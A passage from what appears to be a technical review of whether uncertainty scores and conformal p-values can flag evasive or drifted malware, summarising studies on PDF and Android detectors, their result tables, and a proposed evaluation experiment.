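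Rejecting apps on which two separate detectors disagreed might have worked better. The DeepDrebin ensemble labelled every altered app benign, while the DeepDroid ensemble labelled 90.6% of them malicious, so this rule would have rejected 90.6% of the altered apps. On the ordinary Drebin test set, the ensembles' error rates were 0.63% and 0.95%, so the rule would have rejected at most 1.6% of apps. Li and colleagues didn't test it, and it would be much weaker against an attacker who targeted the instructions too.

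### Disagreement among decision trees

The earliest strong evidence that disagreement can expose evasion comes from research on PDF malware. In *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou (2016) studied PDFrate, a random forest that classifies PDFs using 202 features of their structure and metadata. A random forest is a set of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data, with a random subset of features available at each split. PDFrate's score is the share of trees that vote "malicious".

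They rejected every document that between 25% and 75% of the trees classified as malicious, which is equivalent to rejecting documents with a predictive entropy above 0.81 bits. Each tree votes for only one class, so its own entropy is zero and the forest's predictive entropy equals its mutual information.

The test for false alarms used 100,000 documents collected from a real network, 273 of them malicious. The public Contagio version of PDFrate, trained on 10,000 documents, rejected 1,611 benign documents, or 1.6%. A version from George Mason University, trained on more than 100,000 documents, rejected 455, or 0.46%. Neither version accepted a malicious document as benign.

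The evasion attempts came from two other research groups. Mimicus adds decoy elements to malicious documents so that their features look benign. Reverse mimicry hides malicious content in a benign document and changes as little else as possible. The table shows how the Contagio version handled 100 documents from each attack.

| Attack | Benign by majority vote | Accepted as benign | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
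| Mimicus, features known | 72 | 2 | 96 |
| Mimicus, features and classifier type known | 85 | 7 | 93 |
| Mimicus, features and training data known | 74 | 10 | 90 |
| Mimicus, all three known | 95 | 33 | 67 |
| Reverse mimicry, hidden program | 99 | 77 | 23 |
| Reverse mimicry, hidden PDF | 100 | 93 | 7 |
| Reverse mimicry, added script | 97 | 30 | 70 |

The best-informed attacker using Mimicus got 95 documents past a majority vote but only 33 past the rejection rule. Attackers with partial knowledge did much less well. When Smutz and Stavrou ran the best-informed attacker's documents through the university version, whose training data the attacker didn't have, it accepted only seven as benign. The Contagio version had an advantage because Mimicus built its attacks from malicious documents in the Contagio training set. That version might catch fewer attacks based on malware it had not seen.

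Reverse mimicry was more successful against the Contagio version, though it relied less on knowledge of the detector. The university version accepted 81 of the documents with a hidden PDF but none of those with a hidden program or an added script. PDFrate couldn't read the compressed part of the file that held the malicious PDF, so the hidden content could not make its trees disagree. When the same hidden PDF was extracted, one version scored it 97.6% and the other 100%. Better unpacking, rather than a better uncertainty score, would fix this error.

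The width of the rejection band sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. These are the university version's results on the seven-in-100 attack:

| Vote shares rejected | Benign documents rejected | Attacks accepted as benign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84% |
| 40–60% | 0.15% | 31% |
| 25–75% | 0.46% | 7% |
| 10–90% | 1.27% | 0% |

On this network, the widest band in the table would have sent about 1,270 benign documents to an analyst for every 100,000 that arrived. That rate could be acceptable if the next test is automatic.

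Smutz and Stavrou also tested why the trees disagreed. They built ensembles of 100 support vector machines, a type of classifier that separates the classes with a single boundary. An attack that followed the gradient of one such classifier left the altered documents with an average malware probability of only 8.9%. The researchers then gave each member a random part of either the training data or the features. With part of the data, the ensembles caught none of the attacks, whatever the proportion. With part of the features, the results per 100 documents were:

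| Features per member | Benign documents accepted | Attacks caught, features known | Attacks caught, features and data known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 100 | 99 |
| 7.5% | 41 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 93 | 99 | 92 |
| 12.5% | 94 | 5 | 1 |

"Caught" means rejected or labelled malicious. Ensemble members that use different features are hard to evade all at once, because a change that affects one member's output may not affect another's. But the useful range is very narrow. Increasing each member's share of the features from 10% to 12.5% almost eliminated the protection. The ensemble's behaviour on benign documents did not reveal this loss, so a defender without examples of the attack could easily choose the wrong setting.

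They also applied the rule to Android apps, using a random forest with 891 features related to Drebin's. This test withheld whole malware families from training and involved no attacker. On average, the forest rejected 75.2% of the apps in a withheld family and labelled another 8.2% as malicious. It also rejected about 4.5% of benign apps, roughly ten times the rate of the university's PDF detector.

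### Disagreement among diverse Bayesian networks

Doan and colleagues argue that attackers have to move their malware into regions with little training data. The malware must keep working, so an attacker can't turn it into a typical benign app and instead looks for the smallest change that moves it across the detector's decision boundary. Networks that fit the training data equally well should disagree in regions where that data is sparse.

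Their best results come from Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which trains several networks together and pushes their weights apart. They used ten networks. At each step, network $i$ changes its weights as follows:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_j}\ell(\theta_j) - \gamma\,\nabla_{\theta_j}k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\Big]$$

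Here $n$ is the number of networks, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\ell$ is the training loss. The kernel $k$ is close to 1 for networks with similar weights and close to 0 for very different ones. The first term lowers the loss, and similar networks influence each other most. The second moves network $i$ away from the others, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly.

This could help with features that the training data provides little information about. Ordinary training may leave their weights small and similar in every network, whereas the repulsion can spread them out. If an attacker adds such features to an app, the networks' predictions may then differ. Doan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and different weights don't always produce different predictions. For example, reordering a network's hidden units changes its list of weights but not its output.

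Their Android dataset has about 135,000 benign and 15,000 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. For one attack, they altered more than 4,600 real malicious apps within constraints meant to keep them working. They also attacked the features directly with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step along the gradient and brings the result back within the permitted number of changes. The table gives the AUROC for telling altered malware from unaltered benign apps, where 50% is chance. The uncertainty score is predictive entropy for the single network and mutual information for the rest.

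| Attack and budget | Single network | MC dropout | Variational | Ensemble | SVGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working apps, 30 | 69.6% | 67.9% | 76.6% | 93.8% | 98.5% |
| Working apps, 90 | 52.7% | 63.1% | 74.7% | 89.2% | 97.3% |
| PGD on features, 30 | 13.6% | 17.7% | 18.6% | 74.5% | 97.6% |
| PGD on features, 90 | 12.2% | 15.9% | 16.8% | 54.3% | 97.9% |

SVGD stayed above 97% in every row. Under PGD, the single network, MC dropout and the variational network scored far below 50%, which means that their predictions were usually more certain for the altered malware than for benign apps. A defender could in principle reject suspiciously confident predictions, but this would also reject most of the correct benign labels. An attacker could also avoid such a rule by stopping the attack earlier.

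SVGD also did best on malicious PDFs, although its AUROC was only 82.1% at the smaller of two budgets and 92.6% at the larger. No other method exceeded 76.3%. The researchers found the same pattern with 1,001 altered but still working Windows programs from an earlier study.

These results don't include the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, which can be substantial even when the AUROC is high. If the uncertainty scores of benign and altered apps followed two normal distributions of equal width, then at an AUROC of 97.3% a defender would catch 86% of altered apps by rejecting 5% of benign ones, 65% by rejecting 1% and 35% by rejecting 0.1%. The true distributions may have other shapes. Smutz and Stavrou's figures are easier to use because they show both rates at each threshold.

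The "free" in the title means without losing accuracy on ordinary files. Adversarial training, the usual alternative, adds altered files to the training data and can make a detector worse on unaltered ones. SVGD still lost a little, with an F1 score of 93.5% on ordinary apps compared with 94.5% for the single network.

### Why the results differ

The two neural-network studies have more similar results than their titles suggest. Li and colleagues found that MC dropout and variational networks can be confidently wrong about altered apps, and Doan and colleagues' PGD results show the same. For ordinary ensembles, one study found no usable uncertainty, while the other found a signal that fell towards chance as the attacker made more changes. Only SVGD did well against every Android attack, and Li and colleagues didn't test it.

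The attacker's freedom to make changes seems to have mattered more than their knowledge of the detector. Li and colleagues' attacker had only a substitute for the detector but no stated limit on the number of changes, and drove probabilities to the numerical floor. Doan and colleagues' attacker had perfect knowledge of the detector, yet with a budget of 90 and a requirement that the apps keep working, the ensemble's AUROC was 89.2%. The datasets and network designs also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

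The kind of diversity also mattered. Li and colleagues trained ten networks from different random seeds, and the networks made the same errors. To get disagreement, Smutz and Stavrou needed ensemble members with different features, and Doan and colleagues needed to push the networks' weights apart. Doan and colleagues tried to show that diversity explains their results by measuring the average KL divergence between each network's prediction and the average prediction on altered apps. But this equals the average mutual information, which is their detection score, so the measurement confirms that the SVGD networks disagreed about altered apps but doesn't explain why.

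The choice between entropy and mutual information usually made little difference for ensembles and SVGD, and it mattered most for the variational network. Under one attack with a budget of ten changes, that network's AUROC was 77.4% with predictive entropy and 95.5% with mutual information. With MC dropout on working apps, however, mutual information was seven or eight points worse than entropy.

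### Attacks that target the score

None of these experiments included an attack designed to produce both a benign label and low uncertainty. Mimicus came close unintentionally, because it chose the altered document with the best score on its local copy of PDFrate. Once most trees vote "benign", each additional benign vote also reduces disagreement. When the attacker had full knowledge of PDFrate, this got a third of the documents past the rejection rule, which Mimicus wasn't designed to defeat.

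Doan and colleagues' results suggest that their attacks weren't designed to keep uncertainty low. When the budget of one attack on features rose from five changes to 15, the single network's AUROC rose from 69.2% to 76.5% and SVGD's from 98.0% to 99.9%. An attacker who may make 15 changes can choose to make only five, so a larger budget should never help the defender if the attacker is trying to avoid rejection. The paper also doesn't specify whether PGD targeted the average of all ten networks, as would be natural. It doesn't conclude that uncertainty alone is a strong defence.

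In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) present algorithms that find evasive inputs for tree ensembles. They found both random forests and boosted trees extremely easy to evade on images of handwritten digits. Smutz and Stavrou considered gradient-based attacks on random forests impractical because the boundaries between classes are so complicated, but these algorithms don't rely on a smooth boundary.

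Some evasion algorithms look for the nearest input with a different label. Such an input would tend to lie just across the boundary, where the vote is nearly even and the rejection rule works best. The same is true of attacks on PDFrate. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016) reports evasive variants of all 500 malicious PDFs in its tests, but it counts a variant as evasive if the detector labels it benign. The result shows how unreliable the label is under attack, but not how many variants a defender would still accept after rejecting uncertain votes.

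Research on images gives a reason to expect adaptive attacks to do better. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting altered images and bypassed all of them by redesigning the attack around each method. One that used dropout uncertainty was among the hardest to bypass. Images are easier to alter than programs because a small change to a pixel can't stop an image from working. Attackers may therefore be more limited with malware, but only a test on working files can show by how much.

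In such a test, the attacker would have to target the average prediction of all the ensemble members and try to lower the uncertainty along with the predicted probability of malware. The testers would also need to set the rejection threshold on ordinary files beforehand, then count the malicious files that still work and that the detector accepts as benign. For MC dropout and variational networks, the attacker should average over many random draws, because an attack that succeeds on a single draw may fail on the next scan.

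A designer can also train a network to be uncertain about altered inputs instead of relying on disagreement to appear by itself. Deng and colleagues (2021), in *LiBRe*, warn that uncertainty from Bayesian methods alone may be unreliable for detecting such inputs. They train image networks to give high uncertainty to randomly perturbed images, which greatly improves detection. Random noise suits malware less well, because most random changes to a program's features don't correspond to a working program.

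Secrecy can also help, but only while it lasts. Smutz and Stavrou recommend hiding the training data and the exact vote shares, since an attacker who can see the vote share knows whether each change helped. PDFrate's public website returned the vote share for every submitted document. Even without it, an attacker who can see which files go to a slower test may learn the rejection threshold.

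## Can the score tell drifted files from evasion attempts?

A file with a high uncertainty score may be a new kind of software, or malware that an attacker altered to get past this particular detector. The score can be good at identifying files that differ from familiar ones and still fail to show why they differ.

Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and familiar files have an average score of 0. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of groups in three invented cases:

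| Average score, drifted | Average score, evasion | Drifted vs familiar | Evasion vs familiar | Evasion vs drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

When drifted files and evasion attempts both average 2, the score detects both well but doesn't distinguish between them. When evasion attempts average 0, their low scores separate them from drifted files. This is of little use, because familiar files score just as low, so the defender accepts the evasion attempts too.

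Some training methods make drifted files and evasion attempts harder to tell apart. Yumlembam and colleagues, for example, used altered files in place of unfamiliar ones when training their prior network, so the network is meant to give the same output for both.

### What malware studies have compared

No published malware study appears to have measured how well predictive uncertainty separates drifted files from evasion attempts. Three studies come close.

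Li and colleagues ran the same Drebin-trained detectors on VirusShare apps and on evasion attempts, but they did not compare the two groups' scores. The VirusShare apps were from a different source, not from a later period. The uncalibrated DeepDrebin assigned zero entropy to many of these apps, and the stronger attack also drove its entropy to almost zero. Very low entropy from that detector could therefore mean a familiar app, an unfamiliar one or an attack.

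Doan and colleagues tested both drift and evasion, but with networks trained on different data. For the Android evasion tests, they trained networks on apps from 2017 and 2018. For drift, they trained networks on malware from 2010 to 2012 and tested them on 1,000 malicious apps from 2022 and 2023. They report that the shift was visible in the uncertainty scores, most clearly in predictive entropy. In the evasion tests, mutual information usually did slightly better than entropy. This difference in which measure did best could equally come from the training data or from the kind of change.

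In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) use a drift detector to rank later files and altered malware together by how unusual they are. The defender inspects the most unusual files, 500 in most experiments. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the altered file benign and the file is not among those inspected. In some cases, attacks that worked on the classifier did not work well on the drift detector. But the drift detectors use distances and conformal p-values rather than predictive uncertainty, and this measure of success doesn't show whether an inspected file is drifted or altered.

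### Entropy and mutual information as a pair

Smith and Gal (2018) make the main argument for using mutual information against attacks in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. They hypothesize that altered images lie away from natural images, in a region where the training data hardly constrains the model, so mutual information should be high. Predictive entropy should be high there too, but it is also high for ambiguous natural images, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. A defender who uses entropy would therefore raise false alarms about unaltered images.

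One experiment illustrated this by blending pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, produced blends that still looked like digits. Averaging the pixels produced overlays unlike anything in the training data. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend where the class was ambiguous, but mutual information rose clearly only for the overlays.

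Mutual information was high for the overlays, which were unfamiliar but were not attacks. If the hypothesis is right, a malware detector's mutual information should also be high for a harmless app built on new system functions. This supports using mutual information as a sign of unfamiliarity, but it also suggests that mutual information alone will not identify an attacker.

A defender could instead look at expected entropy and mutual information together. Predictive entropy is their sum, so it can be calculated from the other two scores.

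Smith and Gal's test on photographs of cats and dogs suggests that the pair can carry useful information. They made 20 predictions per image with a dropout network and measured the AUROC for telling attacked images from a mixture of ordinary and randomly noisy ones. These are the results for the smaller of two attack strengths:

| Attack | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 0.07 | 0.73 |
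| Fast gradient method | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.05 | 0.66 |

With the basic iterative method, an attacked image had lower entropy than an unattacked one in 93% of random pairs, and higher mutual information in 73%. At least 66% of pairs must therefore have shown both differences, and in those pairs the attacked image also had lower expected entropy. The overlays differed in having both high entropy and high mutual information, so on images the two measures together might distinguish some attacks from harmless unfamiliar inputs, although the two experiments used different models and data.

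However, the pattern depends on the attack. The fast gradient method barely changed either score. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) also compares measures on attacked images. Epistemic measures did worse than total and aleatoric ones under the fast gradient method but best under PGD. A rule fitted to one attack could therefore fail on another.

The evidence from malware is less encouraging. In Li and colleagues' VirusShare test, entropy and mutual information were so closely related that using both would add little. Doan and colleagues report an AUROC for each score but not how the two scores vary together.

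Another weakness of the pair of scores is that the attacker partly controls it. A low enough average probability forces both scores down, and an attacker who can't lower the probability that far could aim for a combination of scores that is common among drifted files.

### Base rates

Even a good signal will mostly flag drifted files if evasion attempts are rare. Let $R$ be the number of drifted files for each evasion attempt, and let $L$ be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the signal is for an evasion attempt than for a drifted file. If all the files are one or the other, the probability that a flagged file is an evasion attempt is

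$$\Pr(\text{evasion} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{L}{L+R}$$

Suppose 1,000 drifted files and 10 evasion attempts arrive in a month, so $R = 100$. A signal with $L = 10$ might flag 5% of the drifted files and 50% of the evasion attempts. It would then flag 50 drifted files and five evasion attempts, so a flagged file would have a 9% chance of being an evasion attempt. If the signal also flagged some familiar files, that chance would be even lower.

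A stricter threshold raises the probability but misses more attacks. The next table assumes normally distributed scores of equal width and an AUROC of 0.9 between drifted files and evasion attempts, again with $R = 100$:

| Drifted files flagged | Evasion attempts flagged | Likelihood ratio | Flagged files that are evasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 11 | 10% |
| 1% | 30% | 30 | 23% |
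| 0.1% | 10% | 101 | 50% |

At the strictest threshold, half of the flagged files are evasion attempts, but the defender finds only one attempt in ten.

The ratio of 100 to 1 is an assumption, and it can change quickly. If an attacker sends a wave of altered files and $R$ falls to 1, the signal with $L = 10$ is right 91% of the time. Adding a second, independent signal with $L = 10$ also helps, because it raises the combined $L$ to 100. Entropy and mutual information aren't independent, because mutual information is part of the entropy.

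### When the cause matters

If the defender only needs a correct label, it hardly matters whether drift or evasion made the detector uncertain, because an analyst has to decide whether the file is malicious either way. The cause matters more when the defender is looking for an attacker. An evasion attempt suggests that someone is studying the detector, which could justify searching for related files or restricting access to the scores. Those steps are unnecessary when the file is just a new version of a common app.

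Drift can also hide an attack when analysts can inspect only a limited number of files. In Yang and colleagues' setup, the defender can inspect 500 of the test month's 6,212 Windows programs (8%) or 4,103 Android apps (12%). An altered file that ranks 400th reaches an analyst, but if 200 drifted files move ahead of it, it drops to 600th and isn't inspected. A threshold set by workload, as in Herzog and colleagues' tests, has the same weakness, because the defender raises it when drift raises the scores, and moderately uncertain attacks then fall below it.

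Retraining is the other case in which the cause matters. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) argues that a learner should separate genuine changes from malicious ones before it adapts to new data. Yang and colleagues study an attack that exploits this step even when every label is correct:

1. The attacker adds the same set of features to many benign files and uploads them to a platform from which the defender collects files.
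2. The drift detector selects the most unusual of these files for retraining, and an analyst correctly labels them benign.
3. The retrained detector may learn to treat the added features as a sign of a benign file.
4. The attacker adds those features to malware.

An analyst who checks only whether each file is malicious would not notice the attack.

Drift and evasion also need different remedies. *REPLICANT* (2026) compares them over three years of malware. Without any adaptation, the detectors had an F1-based score of 26.7, and an attack with full access to the detector succeeded 99.9% of the time. Active learning, in which analysts label selected new files for retraining, raised the score to 49.8. Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate to 0.1%, but combining it with active learning raised the rate to 19.4%. The paper's own method, which keeps retraining on both ordinary and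 altered files, scored 49.0 with an attack success rate of 0.6%. A defender who generates the altered files can use this method without knowing which rejected files were attacks.

### Evidence from a whole batch

A defender can also compare this month's files with last month's as a group. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* does this with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the earlier files. If the ratio of files outside the boundary to files inside it changes enough, the system retrains the classifier. This achieved accuracy comparable to regular retraining with far fewer retrained models. The test doesn't identify what caused the change, and the researchers note that attackers modify malware both to change its functions and to avoid detection.

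Rare evasion attempts barely change a batch's distribution of uncertainty scores. A common way to compare two batches is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 1% of the files in a batch are altered to evade detection and the rest are unchanged, the statistic for the underlying distributions can't exceed 0.01. A standard test at the 5% significance level would need about 37,000 files in each batch for a gap of that size to be significant. If there are 100 drifted files for each evasion attempt, drift could also move the statistic up to 100 times as far as the attacks do.

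An attacker can try to make the change smaller still. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) altered the features of Windows malware and added a penalty for moving far from the original values. In one test with very small changes, the penalty lowered the KS statistic between the detector's outputs for original and altered malware from 0.018 to 0.012, and the drift monitors raised no alarm with or without it. But a statistic of 0.012 means that the share of malware below any probability, including 0.5, changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, so the attack fooled the detector on hardly any additional files. Larger changes made the attack more successful but the drift easier to see.

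A more useful clue may be that attackers respond to a particular detector. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most drift-detection methods assume that changes are independent of the deployed classifier, whereas attacks depend on it. This suggests keeping a second detector that uses different features and that outsiders can't query. A change in Android should affect both detectors, while an attack on the public one may leave the private one accurate. In Li and colleagues' transfer attack, the DeepDroid ensemble still caught most of the apps that fooled every version of DeepDrebin. Comparing the two detectors would still produce false alarms, because detectors with different features also diverge without an attacker, as Kamol and colleagues' three classifiers did.

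Submission records could also help. An attacker who tests changes against the detector may submit many nearly identical files with steadily falling malware probabilities. Yang and colleagues' attacker adds the same features to all of their malware, so unrelated malware families would suddenly share those features. A popular new library could also spread across families, but it should appear in benign files too.

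### An experiment that could settle the question

Some of the parts already exist. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests two attacks, PGD and MalGuise, on a malware detector that adapts to drift. One kind of defence lowered PGD's success rate from 28.6% to 3.2% but gave no protection against MalGuise, and defences against MalGuise did not stop PGD. A study of uncertainty scores would therefore need several attacks, including some that played no part in choosing the rule. It could proceed as follows:

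1. Train one detector on files up to a certain date, with versions for a deep ensemble, MC dropout, a variational network and SVGD. Set the rejection thresholds on the last months before that date, at coverages of 90%, 95% and 99%.
2. Collect benign and malicious files from each later month in realistic proportions. Make altered copies of both old and new malware, and check that they still work. If only old malware is altered, the file's age could explain a difference in scores.
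3. Use attackers with three levels of knowledge. One has only a substitute model, another has the detector itself, and the third also knows the rejection rule and the typical scores of drifted files.
4. Fit a rule that uses expected entropy and mutual information to tell drifted files from evasion attempts. Test it on later months and on attacks that it has not seen.
5. At each coverage, report the share of each group that the defender accepts. Among the rejected files, report the AUROC between drifted files and evasion attempts, and the likelihood ratio. Repeat this for files labelled benign, so that a difference in labels can't pass for a difference in cause.

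The drifted group needs to be large. To measure a 1% flagging rate to within about a fifth of its value, the researchers would need around 10,000 drifted files, about 100 of which would be flagged.

The group of drifted files would also contain some attacks. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) notes that natural drift in malware occurs alongside deliberate evasion. Malware from later months may include files altered to evade commercial antivirus products. Malware writers did not design those files to evade the experimental detector, but the changes may resemble ones that were designed to, which would make the two groups harder to separate. The researchers could check for this by reporting the results for later benign files separately.

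If the likelihood ratio stayed near 1 for an attacker who knows the rejection rule, the score would barely help distinguish evasion attempts from drifted files. If there were 100 drifted files for each evasion attempt, the ratio would have to reach 100 before half of the flagged files were attacks.

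## How do these scores compare with conformal rejection?

Conformal rejection scores a new file by comparing it with files whose labels the defender already knows. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to malware classifiers. Its method computes a comparison score for each training file by removing that file and retraining the detector on the rest. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this would take 1.9 years of processor time for a detector that trains in ten minutes. It proposes versions that need less computation, including the inductive conformal evaluator, which trains the detector once on part of the training files and keeps the rest as calibration files. This version took 11.5 hours in the same test.

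### From a score to a p-value

The method needs a non-conformity measure, which is a score $\alpha$ of how unusual a file is for its predicted class. Predictive entropy can serve as one, as can the distance from the centre of the class. For a new file $x$ with predicted class $\hat y$, the conformal p-value is the share of calibration files of that class that are at least as unusual:

$$p(x) = \frac{\text{number of calibration files of class } \hat y \text{ with } \alpha_i \geq \alpha(x)}{\text{number of calibration files of class } \hat y}$$

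Suppose a detector labels an app benign with an entropy of 0.40 bits. Of 1,000 benign calibration apps, 30 have an entropy of 0.40 bits or more, so the p-value is 0.03. If the threshold for benign labels is 0.05, the defender rejects the prediction. Another app labelled benign has an entropy of 0.02 bits, and 600 of the calibration apps have an entropy at least that high. Its p-value is 0.60, so the defender accepts the label.

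Each class has its own threshold. Barbero and colleagues try random pairs of thresholds on the calibration files and keep the pair that gives the highest F1 score on accepted files while rejecting less than 15% of all files.

### What exchangeability guarantees

Files are exchangeable if every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition. If a new benign file is exchangeable with the benign calibration files, its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. The chance that its p-value for the benign class is 0.05 or less is then at most 5%. (Strictly, the formula must also count the new file itself, so 30 out of 1,000 becomes 31 out of 1,001.)

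This guarantee limits how often the defender rejects files that really belong to the predicted class, but not how many errors the defender accepts. A malicious file that the detector labels benign is not exchangeable with the benign calibration files, so its p-value could be 0.03 or 0.90.

Dataset shift removes even the limited guarantee, because new files no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration files. The defender may then reject more or fewer correct predictions than planned.

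Barbero and colleagues make use of this failure by interpreting a low p-value as a high probability that the file has drifted. But a p-value of 0.03 does not mean a 97% chance of drift, since about 3% of ordinary files have a p-value that low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 files have drifted, and half of those get a p-value of 0.03 or less. About 30 of the 990 ordinary files will too, so only 5 of these roughly 35 files, or one in seven, have drifted.

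P-values are stronger evidence about a whole batch. Without shift, about 50 of 1,000 benign files should have a p-value of 0.05 or less. If 80 do, the excess is about three standard deviations, even after allowing for chance variation in the 1,000 calibration files. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a sign that the detector needs retraining.

### P-values keep the order of files within a class

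Among files with the same predicted label, a p-value only re-expresses the score. The argument takes three steps:

1. If one file has a higher score than another, every calibration file that is at least as unusual as the first is also at least as unusual as the second. The first file's p-value therefore can't be higher.
2. With 1,000 calibration files and a threshold of 0.05, the defender accepts a file if at least 50 calibration scores are as high as its own. This is the same as accepting it if its score is no higher than the 50th-highest calibration score.
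3. Every p-value threshold thus corresponds to an ordinary threshold on the score, one for each predicted class.

With entropy as the measure, conformal rejection amounts to two entropy thresholds, one for benign labels and one for malicious labels. If two files have different labels, this can change which one goes to an analyst first. Suppose benign calibration files rarely have an entropy above 0.1 bits, while malicious ones often reach 0.8. A file labelled benign at 0.2 bits may then get a p-value of 0.01, and a file labelled malicious at 0.6 bits may get 0.20. Conformal rejection would reject the file labelled benign first, whereas a single entropy threshold would start with the file labelled malicious.

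The p-value adds no evidence about the file beyond the uncertainty score. If a detector misclassifies an evasion attempt and its prediction has almost zero entropy, nearly every calibration file is at least as uncertain, so the p-value is close to 1 and the defender accepts the wrong label.

Barbero and colleagues point out that any order-preserving transformation of the nonconformity measure leaves the p-values unchanged. For a binary detector, predictive entropy and the closeness of the probability to 0.5 therefore give identical p-values. Temperature scaling of a single network also leaves the p-values unchanged, provided the engineer applies it to the calibration files too.

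The p-value can even lose information. Every file more unusual than all the calibration files gets a p-value of zero, so an analyst can't tell from the p-value which is the most unusual, although the original score still ranks them.

### Measures based on distance

A non-conformity measure can add evidence if it uses information that the probability doesn't. Suppose a detector gives a new app a 0.001 probability of malware, but the app lies farther from the centre of the benign class than 995 of 1,000 benign calibration apps. Its p-value is 0.005 if the measure is distance from the centre, but could be close to 1 if the measure is entropy. Barbero and colleagues list another possible measure, the share of an app's nearest neighbours that belong to the other class.

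The extra evidence comes from the distance, and the defender could set a threshold on it without calculating p-values. The distance also has to be useful evidence, and CADE's distances ranked errors poorly in Herzog and colleagues' tests. Converting them to p-values would not have corrected their order within a class.

### Transcend's successor on later Android apps

Barbero and colleagues tested p-values on 259,235 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They trained and calibrated a linear support vector machine with Drebin features on apps from 2014, then tested it on each of the next 48 months. They measured non-conformity by closeness to the boundary between the classes, which reflects low confidence rather than distance from the training data.

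The next table gives the average monthly F1 for three versions. The approximate version retrains the detector ten times, each time without a tenth of the training files, and pools the resulting p-values. The cross-conformal version keeps ten detectors, each with its own calibration files, and accepts a label if most of the ten accept it.

| | Approximate | Inductive | Cross-conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
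| P-value runs, all files | 0.480 | 0.440 | 0.483 |
| P-value runs, accepted files | 0.829 | 0.762 | 0.950 |
| Probability runs, all files | 0.456 | 0.405 | 0.455 |
| Probability runs, accepted files | 0.531 | 0.388 | 0.532 |

The p-values seem far better than the probabilities, and Barbero and colleagues conclude that the p-values justify the extra computation. But a probability that rises steadily with distance from the boundary would put files with the same label in the same order as the p-values, so at least part of the gap must have another cause. The two sets of runs did not use identical predictions, since their F1 scores differ even without rejection, and their coverage was not matched. The p-value rules rejected an average of 26 apps a day, or roughly a fifth of all apps, although the limit in calibration was 15%.

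The way the researchers chose the thresholds may explain more of the gap. F1 doesn't count correct benign labels, so thresholds chosen to maximize it can reject many of them without lowering the score. Suppose a detector finds 40 of 100 malicious apps and raises 5 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.55. If the defender then rejects 150 apps labelled benign, 45 of which are malicious, F1 on the accepted apps rises to 0.80, although 70% of the rejected labels were correct.

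In this example, F1 on the rejected files is zero because none of them is a correct detection. Barbero and colleagues report the same value for the approximate and inductive versions in every month. This shows that the rules rejected no correct detections, but not that all the rejected predictions were wrong, as they conclude. The collection averages about 14 malicious apps a day, so many of the 26 daily rejections must have been benign apps, and F1 doesn't measure how many of those the detector had labelled correctly.

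The cross-conformal result is harder to attribute to thresholds alone. The method's ten detectors learn from different training files, so their votes add some evidence of disagreement, much as the votes in an ensemble do.

Two smaller tests used Windows programs from 2017 and PDFs collected over five weeks in 2012. For the Windows programs, the measure was the probability from boosted trees. P-values did better than probability thresholds, which rejected many correct predictions, but the equivalence argument applies here too. For the PDFs, the measure was the share of trees that disagreed with the forest's label. There was little drift, and the probability thresholds worked much better than they had on Android, though they rejected too few errors.

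Barbero and colleagues also tested CP-Reject, an earlier method that relies on exchangeability to limit the number of errors it accepts. On the Android apps, F1 was about the same for accepted and rejected apps, so CP-Reject did not separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. It did much better on the PDFs, as one would expect if drift caused the failure on Android.

### Two thresholds in place of one

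Yumlembam and colleagues report enough counts to check the equivalence argument. They split the EMBER files at random into 60% for training, 10% for calibration and 30% for testing. They then applied the EMBER-trained detectors and thresholds to BODMAS and to UCSB, a collection of mostly packed programs. They also trained and tested separate detectors on UCSB alone.

The table compares a probability threshold with p-values based on the same probability. The detector averages the calibrated probabilities of boosted trees and one neural network.

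| Test | Rule | Benign labels accepted: correct | Benign labels accepted: wrong | Malicious labels accepted: correct | Malicious labels accepted: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Threshold | 134,096 | 87 | 149,475 | 32 |
| EMBER | P-values | 135,881 | 98 | 135,297 | 2 |
| BODMAS | Threshold | 56,194 | 10 | 51,839 | 58 |
| BODMAS | P-values | 58,118 | 14 | 40,630 | 8 |
| UCSB, trained on UCSB | Threshold | 15,712 | 40 | 37,369 | 63 |
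| UCSB, trained on UCSB | P-values | 18,013 | 166 | 18,903 | 1 |
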